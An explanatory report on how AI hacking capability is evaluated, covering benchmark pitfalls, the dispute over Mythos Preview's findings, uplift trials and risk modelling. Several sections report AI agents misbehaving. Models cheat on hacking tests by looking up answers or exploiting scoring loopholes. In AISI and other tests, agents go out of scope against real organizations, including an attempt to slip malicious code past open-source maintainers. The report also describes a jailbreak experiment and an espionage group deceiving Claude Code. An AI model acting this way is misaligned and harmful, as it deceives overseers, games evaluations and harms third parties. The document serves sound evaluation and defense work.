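Suppose an agent working on a hard task succeeds once in 200 attempts when each attempt costs $1, so each success costs $200 on average. At $10 per attempt, it succeeds once in four, and each success costs $40. At $50 per attempt, it succeeds once in three, and each success costs $150, because most of the extra money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success on their difficult tasks also fell and then rose as the budget grew. An evaluator who tested only the $1 attempts would overestimate the cost of a successful attack by a factor of five.

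Cost per solved task works best as a measure for one task at a time. Over a whole benchmark, an agent that solves only the easy tasks can look cheap. In Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' comparison, Mistral Vibe had the lowest cost per solved task, at $97, but it solved only 10 tasks, while Codex solved 15 at an average of $114. Because cost alone would favor the agent that solved fewer tasks, evaluators need to report the success rate as well.

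Token prices fall, so a test limited to what an ordinary criminal can afford today may also understate what that criminal could do with the same model a year later.

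## Why can tests overstate the danger?

When a model passes a hacking test, the evaluator at first knows only that it met the scoring rule. The target may have been much easier than a real one, or the model may have passed without the skill the test was meant to measure.

### Easy targets

Liu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory warn that models can look more capable than they are when every target is guaranteed to have a flaw, an assumption they call a "presumption of guilt". They extended *PACEbench* (2025), a benchmark of known flaws in web software, to 32 test environments. In the simplest tasks, the agent attacks one vulnerable machine. In others, it faces several machines, some of which may have no flaw, or has to break into one machine to reach the next. In the last group, the target is behind a web application firewall, which blocks requests that look like attacks.

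| Model | One vulnerable machine | Several machines | Chained attacks | Behind a firewall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 37% | 13% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 37% | 7% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47% | 16% | 7% | 0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 35% | 5% | 0% | 33% |

Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by about two thirds when it had to work out which machine to attack, while GPT-5.2's fell very little. Many agents got stuck investigating machines that had no vulnerabilities.

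In the original *PACEbench*, no model got past any of the three firewalls. The February 2026 scores show three models each getting past one, but the accompanying text still says that none succeeded. The models' overall scores include those successes, so the text may be left over from the earlier version. If the scores are right, models had begun to get past such defenses within four months, though one success in five attempts counted as a pass.

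The models in this comparison all date from before February 2026. The Astra models have since beaten stronger defenses of other kinds in Zero Energy (with some help from a setup error), and GPT-6 Astra has also done so in a widely used browser. Neither target had a planted flaw. These results don't show how the Astra models would do against the *PACEbench* firewalls, but they make it hard to argue that AI agents can't beat production-grade defenses.

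### Nobody watching

The AI Security Institute's early ranges had no defenders, and a rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model completes a 32-step attack in 60% of undefended runs. If defenders have a 5% chance at each step of noticing the model and shutting it out, it gets through all 32 steps without being shut out only about 19% of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19), and its success rate falls from 60% to about 12%.

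The real drop could be smaller, because a model that detected it was being watched might act more quietly. However, Irregular's tests gave little sign that newer models are getting better at this.

One could reply that many organizations have nobody watching their networks either, and that an attacker who fails can try another target. With a 12% chance of success per target, an attacker who tries ten similar companies has about a 70% chance of breaking into at least one. The 12% figure is more relevant to a spy who wants one specific company's secrets. AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses, which would replace the assumed 5% with a measurement.

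### Leaked answers and shortcuts

GPT-6 Astra did much better on the original ExploitBench than on OpenAI's version with fresh flaws, perhaps partly because it had memorized published solutions. Irregular notes that success on a known flaw can reflect both recall and skill, since the model may still have to adapt a memorized solution to the target system.

An agent with internet access can also look up the answer during the test. CAISI searched its records and found that GPT-5 had done this three times on Cybench and o3 had done it once. CAISI also found that it had accidentally left one of the flags in a configuration file that agents could read. The effect on scores was small. CAISI estimates that at least 0.3% of Cybench attempts succeeded through published solutions.

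A flawed scoring rule can let an agent pass without solving the task. In one CVE-Bench task, the agent was supposed to use a particular flaw to make a server hang. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with data until it stopped responding, and the scoring program counted this as a success. Flooding is an old method that takes little skill, so the pass is almost no evidence of whether the model can exploit flaws. CAISI found that several models had used loopholes like this one. The benchmark's developers have since closed some of them, and *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that agents' success rates fell as a result.

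AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked tried to cheat in some of the hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Asking the models afterwards doesn't help much, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

Most attempts to cheat fail, though. Agents often tried to guess the flags in CAISI's Cybench tests and never got one right. AISI reads the records of its published tests by hand and knows of no case in which a model cheated successfully without being caught. Cheating therefore probably adds little to scores checked this carefully, but unchecked results deserve more suspicion.

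### Riegler and colleagues' experiments

In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues argue that current tests overstate harm and credit the model with ability that belongs to the system around it. They ran one experiment on each point.

The experiment on harm tested safeguards, not hacking skill. Five copies of a small model with 1.2 billion parameters tried to get two larger models, GPT-4o and Claude, to help with making explosives, writing a phishing email and breaking into a computer. The copies shared what had worked and refined their approach over 15 rounds, making 225 attempts against each larger model. GPT-4o and Claude judged whether the other had complied, and one of the researchers then read every response marked as a success.

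| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks according to the AI judge | 61% | 40% |
| Usable harmful content according to the human reader | 46% | 0% |

Claude often refused in neatly structured answers, which the judge wrongly scored as compliance. Going by the judges' scores, Claude would have seemed about two thirds as easy to misuse as GPT-4o, but the human reader found nothing usable in Claude's answers.

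The figure of zero depends on what one person counted as harmful. That person read each response once and kept no record of the individual decisions. When Riegler and colleagues had AI graders apply a published scoring guide that also counts partial compliance, two graders rated 12% and 5% of Claude's responses harmful, compared with 43% and 44% of GPT-4o's, so there was still a large difference between the models. The judge's error was also much smaller for GPT-4o, as about three quarters of the supposed successes were real. Both models are now old, and only one of the three requests was about breaking into a computer, so these percentages can't be used to correct today's hacking scores.

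To test which parts of the system deserved credit, the team planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines. The full system, which combined the same small model with pattern-matching rules, handmade test inputs and a tool that detects memory errors, found all nine in about four minutes on a laptop. Without the handmade parts, the model triggered none of the flaws and pointed to the right line of code for only two, so the full system's success came almost entirely from conventional software.

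The team had tuned the system on these same nine flaws through five versions, and they acknowledge that a score of nine out of nine is not evidence of how it would do on other programs. One early version scored 100% by reading the answers in the program's comments. The difference between nine and zero is better evidence, but it comes from a tiny model. With stronger models, the choice of model can make a large difference. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried several hundred times to exploit flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine and succeeded twice. In a rerun, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

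Crediting the model for results that came mostly from the scaffold doesn't necessarily overstate the danger, because the victim suffers the same harm either way. The mistake matters more when deciding what to restrict. In this experiment, withholding the small model would have achieved almost nothing, because the other tools found the flaws. Riegler and colleagues accept that the typical attacker lacks the expertise to build such a system, but they argue that states and organized criminals have it, and that anyone can use a scaffold once someone has published it. They still consider restrictions on frontier models necessary, though insufficient.

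### False alarms

A model that searches code for flaws also reports some that aren't real. The share of reports that are real is the model's *precision*. It depends partly on how many flaws there are to find:

precision = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of code samples that are flawed, s the share of flawed samples the model reports, and f the share of sound samples it reports by mistake. Suppose a model reports 90% of flawed samples and 5% of sound ones.

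| Share of samples that are flawed | Real flaws in 1,000 reports | False alarms in 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in a test set | 947 | 53 |
| 1%, as in well-checked software | 154 | 846 |

The model is equally good in both rows, but someone who knew only its precision on the test set would greatly overestimate how many real flaws it had found in the software. If each report takes an hour to check, finding each real flaw takes a little over an hour of checking in the test set and about six and a half hours in the software.

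The software's maintainers often do this work, and in open-source projects many are volunteers. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort blames a flood of worthless reports for the end of the reward program at curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Anthropic pays outside security firms to check many of its findings first, but it sends others to maintainers without that check, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

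This criticism is weaker for flaws that are easy to verify. If a model claims to have found a memory error, a program can run the model's input and detect whether the error occurs. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox were real. False alarms are therefore a bigger problem for counts of reported flaws than for tests like ExploitBench, where the agent must produce a working exploit.

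Even a real flaw may be harmless because, as Irregular notes, the faulty code may never run in normal use, or an attacker may be unable to reach it.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview's discoveries

On April 7, 2026, Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. They also said they had identified thousands more flaws of high or critical severity. Software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, so the team withheld the details of most of them. For some, it published *hashes*, short codes computed from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute its hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed.

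The claim of "thousands" rested on a sample of 198 reports. Security contractors reviewed them and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the rest was extrapolation. The sample was large enough, since 89% of 198 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 84% to 93%. A better objection is that it wasn't random, because Anthropic first submitted the reports it considered most severe. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* added that the model's 244-page system card contained no count of zero-days and no false-positive rate.

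Anthropic began publishing running totals in May. The table combines the May figures from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* with the November figures from Anthropic (2026). The November figures include findings by other Claude models.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
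| Confirmed as real by those firms | 1,726 (91%) | 6,009 (94%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

The firms Anthropic hired had confirmed thousands of flaws by November, though most of the possible flaws still awaited outside review. Flaws counted as "real" include those that someone had already reported and those that maintainers are unlikely to fix. In November, Anthropic also lowered some of its totals because many of its reported findings were duplicates of one another, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

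The severity ratings were less reliable. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical, and agreed that 62% were that severe. Among findings rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Garrity also doubted that so many findings were real, because Anthropic's public list contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. This argument is weaker, since Anthropic may withdraw an entry just because it has edited the details.

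*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how the curl project received reports of five supposedly confirmed flaws. The project's security team concluded that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real flaw of low severity. Five reports are too few to estimate a general rate of false alarms. Curl has also been checked unusually thoroughly, so one would expect more false alarms for each real flaw. Mozilla, by contrast, found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

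In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called it "fishy" that maintainers had fixed so few of the flaws Mythos found, and denied that it was better at finding flaws than other models. Anthropic explains the small number of fixes by saying that people take far longer to check, report and repair flaws than the model takes to find them. That is plausible, but by November maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

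Several people tried to find the same flaws with cheaper models. Fort, whose company AISLE sells a competing system, gave eight models the piece of FreeBSD code that contained one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight found it, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. Only one of the eight fully worked out a subtler flaw in OpenBSD. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* replies that these models had far less to do than Mythos Preview, because Fort had told them where to look.

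Finding a flaw is also weaker evidence of skill if the model reports flaws in code that has none. Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each, and they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs.

AISLE then partly answered the objection about hints. Its *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that used small models to search whole codebases. The scanner repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw and found new ones that maintainers confirmed. flyingpenguin's *Mythos Glasswing board brief* (2026) reports that another researcher, Provos, had reproduced a showcase finding and discovered new zero-days with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1. The brief advised companies not to pay extra for Mythos until someone had independently verified Anthropic's statements.

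The critics were largely right that cheaper models in a good scaffold can find many of the same kinds of flaws. It is still unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding them. Mozilla's tenfold increase suggests a large advantage, but the comparison is between different versions of Firefox, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

The evidence that Mythos Preview was far better at exploiting flaws is much stronger. AISLE's experiments did not test exploitation, since its models only described attacks and never ran them. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored far above every publicly available model. Anthropic supported that benchmark's development, but Mythos Preview also outperformed all earlier models in AISI's separate tests on The Last Ones.

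## Does AI make real attackers more effective?

In nearly all the tests described so far, an agent worked alone on a target that researchers had chosen. Real attackers choose their own targets and bring their own skills and tools, and many don't need a difficult exploit because a stolen password is enough. To find out how much AI helps them, researchers can give people a hacking task and compare those who have AI with those who don't, or they can look for signs of AI in past attacks. Experiments give clearer answers, but they are slow and use volunteers instead of criminals. Studying past attacks avoids relying on volunteers, though outsiders rarely learn how the attackers worked.

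### How an uplift study works

To measure uplift, researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give one group access to AI and compare the results. They can't give one person the same task with and without AI, because someone who has solved a task already knows the answer. Random assignment means the groups differ in skill, patience and motivation only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance would plausibly produce. The group without AI, called the control group, should still have search engines and ordinary hacking tools.

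A comparison without random assignment is much harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour contest between 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human-only teams. The AI teams completed challenges at a significantly higher rate. But the teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and a team that can set up a hacking agent may already be stronger than average.

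The choice of task also affects the measured uplift, which will be zero if the task is so hard that nobody finishes it or so easy that everybody does, no matter how much the AI helped along the way.

### RAND's trial with chatbots

AISI commissioned RAND, an American research organization, to run a randomized trial with people below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 157 participants, who took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Some were novices, and others had a technical background, which sometimes included cybersecurity. Half had access to AI, and the other half formed the control groups.

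The models included GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the best available in August 2025. Participants used them as chatbots and had to ask for advice, carry it out themselves and report the results back. They had eight hours to work on three attack chains, each a complete attack. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

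On the easiest chain, the share of novices who finished was 18 percentage points higher with AI access, and the share of technical participants who finished was 5 points higher. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant, so chance in which participants were assigned AI access could have produced differences of that size.

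A rough calculation shows why an uplift of 18 points could fail to reach significance in a trial like this. If a share p₁ of the n₁ people with AI succeed, and a share p₂ of the n₂ people without it, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

If half of the 157 participants were novices, each group would have had about 39 of them. If 38% of the novices with AI finished and 20% of those without it did, the margin of error on that 18-point difference would be about 20 points, so the true uplift could be anywhere from −2 to 38 points. That range includes both no effect and a near tripling of the novices' success rate. Halving the margin would take four times as many people. The lack of a significant result is therefore weak evidence that the chatbots of 2025 were useless to novices.

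The harder chains provide even less evidence about uplift, because almost everyone failed them. A chatbot might have helped many participants get halfway through, but the completion rate would still have been close to zero in both groups.

In partial results, novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that the AI gave people basic skills, motivation or both, so they kept going instead of giving up. If that is right, chatbots may affect how many people attempt an attack more than how well each of them performs.

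Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either. Comparing speeds can also mislead because it leaves out everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker participants finish, those who finished with AI would include more slow people than those who finished without it, and the comparison would understate how much time AI saved.

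Refusals also held participants back. Half of those with AI access had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those who were refused needed three or more follow-up questions. Someone using an open-weight model that refuses less would have lost less time.

### The same tasks, given to agents

RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, and model use cost less than $20 in total. The researchers gave simple instructions that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and stepped in only when programs stopped responding.

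RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that had defeated both novices and fairly technical people with chatbots. The follow-up was not a second trial, since researchers ran the agents and there was no control group. But when an agent can do the whole task, it gives a lower bound on uplift:

uplift ≥ agent's success rate alone − person's success rate without AI

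This holds for anyone who can start the agent and doesn't interfere with it. People without AI almost never succeeded on the harder chains, so if the agents solve those chains reliably, the uplift is close to 100 percentage points. The trial had found almost no uplift on the same chains.

RAND had switched to newer models and also had them run commands themselves as agents instead of advising a person. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes, though scaffolds are known to make a large difference. One agent also benefited from progress that a different model had left on the target, so at least one recorded time is probably too short. The targets were passive systems with known ways in. Sperisen and colleagues think such tests are approaching saturation and recommend adding defenders who can detect and respond to an attack.

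The two reports appeared four weeks apart, on May 28 and June 25, 2026. The trial in the May report tested models from August 2025, nine months earlier. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows almost fourfold in nine months. RAND measured the older chatbots correctly, but a reader who took its report as a description of the AI available in May would have badly underestimated the threat.

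Researchers can't recruit and test 157 people every few months, but they can rerun the same tasks with new agents whenever a stronger model appears, as RAND did for less than the price of a meal. If the agents fail, the human trial remains the better guide, because people may succeed with an agent that fails on its own. If the agents succeed, the trial's estimate of uplift is out of date. The trial is still useful for measuring what agent runs can't, such as where novices give up and how much refusals slow them down.

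### People working with an agent

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent trial, tested people working with AI agents. It matched 40 participants in pairs, mainly by their experience of penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission), and randomly chose one member of each pair to be allowed AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a network. Only the network's outermost section was reachable from outside. The participants with AI used Claude Code running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model that rarely refuses requests, so criminals could assemble much the same setup.

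Participants reported the weaknesses they had demonstrated, and experts scored each one from 1 point (information with no demonstrated impact) to 8 points (complete control of a machine or its main function). Yu and colleagues also let the agent attack the network once by itself.

| | People with AI | People without AI | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
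| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | no |
| Acted outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had both a higher score and more findings. If AI made no difference and each pair were a coin toss, at least 18 pairs would favor the same side in only about one in 2,500 such studies. With AI, 65% of people reached the internal network, compared with 15% without it. This 50-point uplift is large, but with 20 people in each group, the true figure could be anywhere from about 20 to 70 points.

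The agent's result when it ran alone shows how a total score can mislead. It outscored the average person with AI by accumulating findings in the outer section of the network, but it never reached the internal network, whereas 65% of the people who used it did. Those people intervened 1,131 times, or roughly once every eight and a half minutes per person, and in nearly half of these interventions they told the agent what to do next. An evaluator who tested the agent only on its own would have missed what it could do with a person steering it. However, a single failed run is weak evidence about the agent itself. Even if it could reach the internal network alone in 65% of runs, it would fail a single run about a third of the time.

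AI didn't replace expertise among the top scorers. The highest individual score was 158, from a participant without AI, while the best participant with AI scored 135. Participants without AI also found 16 weaknesses that nobody with AI found, 11 of them rated high or critical.

Yu and colleagues found a much clearer effect than RAND, and several differences between the trials could explain it. Yu and colleagues' trial used a newer AI that worked as an agent, and its participants already did penetration testing. Participants also earned credit for every step forward, while RAND's main measure counted only completed attacks.

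Participants with AI also took 505 actions against systems they had no permission to test, compared with 8 in the group without AI, although four people accounted for 87% of the 505. A hired tester who does this may break the law or damage the client's systems. A criminal doesn't work within such limits, but an agent that goes after unplanned targets could still expose the criminal.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

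In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that in September it had detected a group using Claude Code to spy on roughly thirty organizations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the campaign was the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous cyberattack at scale outside a laboratory.

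The group had tricked the model into treating the work as defensive testing. Anthropic estimated that the model then did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It explored the targets' networks, found and exploited vulnerabilities, collected passwords, moved between machines and sorted the stolen data, while people stepped in at a few decision points. A small number of the intrusions succeeded.

The share of work done by AI isn't the same as uplift, but it puts a limit on how much more the group could do with the same staff. If AI takes over a share s of the work and costs people no time at all, then

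possible increase in output = 1 / (1 − s)

This gives a fivefold increase at 80% and tenfold at 90%. The real increase was probably smaller, because the model overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, so the operators had to check its work. If checking took a tenth as long as doing the whole job by hand, the fivefold increase would shrink to a little over threefold, and the tenfold increase to fivefold. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the invented results a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

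Outside analysts pointed out that the tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source. They said the new elements were how the group coordinated the tools and how many targets it could attack. A state-sponsored group could presumably have broken into some of these organizations without AI. The campaign is therefore good evidence that AI can raise the number of attempts, but weaker evidence that it makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

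The estimate of 80% to 90% also deserves some caution. Anthropic could see what its agent did and outsiders could not, but it also sells the agent. The figure also depends on how one counts work. A person who spends ten minutes choosing the right target may contribute more to the outcome than an agent that runs commands for hours.

### How common is AI in real attacks?

Until 2025, documented misuse of AI mostly involved help with parts of an attack, such as writing deceptive emails, developing malware faster, translating, or researching targets. Since then, some security firms have described attackers' use of AI as routine. In TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, calls AI-enabled attacks "the new normal" and says AI lets attackers do more with less expertise. His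 impression is informed, because his company sees many attacks, but it isn't a measure of how often AI made a difference in them.

Official bodies have been more reserved. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre pointed out in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time were noisy and fairly easy to detect. Woodward and Rogoyski write that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions, and that the AI campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as missing updates, default passwords and exposed services. They conclude that AI does not yet let attackers break into well-maintained systems. That may be true of known attacks, but models have broken into hardened networks and browsers in tests, so it is now a poor guide to what attackers could do.

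In a survey by Yu and colleagues, 159 of 167 people with penetration testing experience had used language models for it in the previous twelve months, and 87% of those users said that a person still had to intervene. The survey went out through security communities and may have attracted people interested in AI. Criminals have similar reasons to save time as penetration testers, although those who use a closed model risk losing their account. If most criminals adopt AI too, the share of attacks that involve it will approach 100% and be a poor measure of how much AI helps attackers. A more useful measure would be how many attacks would have failed, or never started, without AI.

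An inflated figure got wide attention in 2025. A working paper by researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security attributed about 80% of ransomware attacks to AI. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) The paper covered some 2,800 attacks, so supporting the figure would have required evidence of how criminals had prepared more than 2,200 of them, which investigators seldom have. Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, objected that the paper lacked good evidence for its claims that well-known criminal groups had used AI. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper.

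Such evidence is scarce because nobody sees the whole attack. The victim may find the attacker's commands and programs, but code written by a model looks much like code written by a person. The model's developer can see the conversation, but often can't tell whether the user is a criminal or a hired tester, or whether the attack worked. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on a private machine, the developer sees nothing. The number of reported cases is therefore the result of several filters:

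reported cases = AI-assisted attacks × share noticed × share recognized as AI-assisted × share made public

Suppose there are 1,000 AI-assisted attacks in a year. Victims notice half of them, someone recognizes the AI's part in a tenth of those, and a fifth of the recognized cases become public. The public count is then 10. If investigators recognized AI's part twice as often the next year, the count would rise to 20 even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

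Counts can also be too high. Under a broad definition, if a criminal group once asked a chatbot to polish a ransom note, all of its attacks count as AI-enabled, even those that would have gone the same way without AI. Security companies gain from such definitions because frightened customers buy more. AI developers can gain too, since a model that seems dangerous also seems powerful. Woodward and Rogoyski describe some of the developers' announcements about dangerous models as marketing by "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt".

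A commercial motive is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't make a claim false. Much of that evidence is now held privately, so Aguirre and colleagues recommend that developers and threat-intelligence teams, which track attackers, build a widely accessible database linking misuse of AI to actual attacks. The database would make it possible to match a developer's record of a suspicious conversation with a victim's record of an intrusion.

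### Test agents that acted on real systems

Some of the best-documented AI intrusions of 2026 came from hacking tests, not criminals. In July and August, several developers and evaluators disclosed that agents in these tests had acted against real organizations. Evaluators record everything an agent does, so they know far more about these cases than investigators usually know about a crime.

OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its most capable models had reached the production systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, finding a zero-day in the process. The models were running with reduced safeguards in an environment that the company believed was isolated. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin a review of its own tests on July 23, and the review turned up three incidents. According to the American radio station WDEZ, Anthropic blamed a misconfigured test environment at an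 outside evaluator. On July 29, Irregular notified OpenAI of an incident involving OpenAI's models in CTF-style tests, and Meta reported that its AI had hacked another company in early August.

The most detailed public account is AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges, with open internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organizations.

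| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that several cases came close to succeeding.

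Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% Wilson interval of 11% to 35%. The real uncertainty is larger, because one agent left material in public that later agents found and used. The rate also depends heavily on the setup. AISI had not told the agents what they must not do on the internet, and in a number of runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the permitted scope. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

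Nobody had asked for these actions. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt, but that is a poor explanation for AISI's case, because AISI is a government institute that discovered the behavior in its own tests and had to admit that its monitoring had been inadequate.

Anthropic's incidents are informative about ability because the targets were real. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* reports that two of the affected organizations noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, although the model had used relatively basic techniques. Anthropic also overlooked the earliest of the three incidents, which dated from April, for about three months. If both the victim and the company whose model carried out an intrusion can overlook it, published counts of AI attacks probably omit many others.

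We can't calculate a success rate from these incidents, because nobody chose the targets to be representative and outsiders don't know how many other systems the agents tried and failed to enter. AISI's cases are mostly evidence of persistence, since people's caution stopped the serious attempts. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are stronger evidence of hacking skill, because the models got in.

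Evaluators disagree somewhat about what the agents understood. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes most of the problems it found to faulty controls on internet access and says the models mainly believed they were in a simulation. AISI's findings are mixed, and it can't yet tell when its agents knew they were acting on the real world. What the agents understood matters a great deal for whether people can trust them with legitimate work, but less for estimating what attackers could do, because an attacker would tell the agent to attack a real target.

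### How AISI changed its tests

AISI noticed the activity on July 28, three days after it began, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert and later paused its riskiest hacking tests. By October 1, it had made three changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its testing.

AISI tightened control over internet access, which testers must now justify instead of granting by default. It added live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the permitted scope. It also reviewed how it designs tests. Evaluators are to assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, limit in advance what it could reach, and check that each task can be solved by the intended route. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet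 access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models for several weeks and built a system to detect out-of-scope actions as they happen.

The new rules make tests safer but less realistic. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet to look up flaws and download tools. The Astra models' results on Zero Energy may be too low for this reason. Evaluators could copy useful tools and public information into the test network, but the agent would then have only what they had thought to include.

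## How are test results turned into a risk level?

RAND's agents completed attacks that almost nobody had managed with a chatbot, for less than $20 in total. The result shows what the models can do, but not how many more companies criminals will break into next year or how much the victims will lose. To estimate that, analysts need a threat model that includes facts no hacking test provides. Most AI developers don't make a full estimate. Instead, they define a *capability threshold*, a level of ability that requires stronger safeguards, and judge whether each new model has reached it.

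### Building a threat model

The analyst first chooses an attacker and a target. A ransomware gang and a foreign intelligence service differ in skill, budget and patience, and the same model may help one far more than the other. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies start from the worst plausible outcomes and study past disasters such as NotPetya, a destructive program that spread between companies worldwide in 2017. It also asks them to write down their assumptions, including which tools and skills the attacker already has.

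Next, the analyst divides the attack into stages and works out what stops this attacker at each one today. Some stages are easy for almost anyone, but the bottlenecks take rare skill or a lot of time. The analyst tests the model on the bottlenecks and estimates how much more often attacks would succeed with its help. Finally, the analyst estimates how many more attacks people would attempt and how much harm would follow.

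For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind analyzed more than 12,000 instances of AI use in cyberattacks, collected by Google's threat-intelligence staff, and condensed them into seven typical attack chains. They looked for the stages of each chain where AI could most reduce the cost of an attack. Using real cases ties the analysis to attacks that people attempt. But the cases come from a time of weaker models, so they are a poor guide to attacks that became practical only with today's agents.

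Rodriguez and colleagues also found that existing tests neglected some stages, including evasion. Evasion was the one skill in Irregular's tests at which GPT-6 Astra had hardly improved. If detection stops most attackers, Astra's progress at finding and exploiting flaws matters less than it seems.

A company can also link a threat model to the wrong test. The Frontier Model Forum gives SWE-bench Verified as an example of a cyber benchmark and lists three developers that cite it. The benchmark tests whether a model can fix ordinary software bugs, so a high score is at best indirect evidence about any stage of an attack.

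### A worked example

Suppose criminals attack medium-sized companies in four stages. The numbers in this example are invented. Each chance of success applies to an attacker who has already reached that stage.

| Stage | Chance of success | Cost of trying |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a foothold | 0.5 | $2,000 |
| Gaining administrator rights | 0.4 | $2,000 |
| Reaching the important machines | 0.5 | $5,000 |
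| Stealing the data before anyone intervenes | 0.2 | $10,000 |

An attempt succeeds as a whole with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2%.

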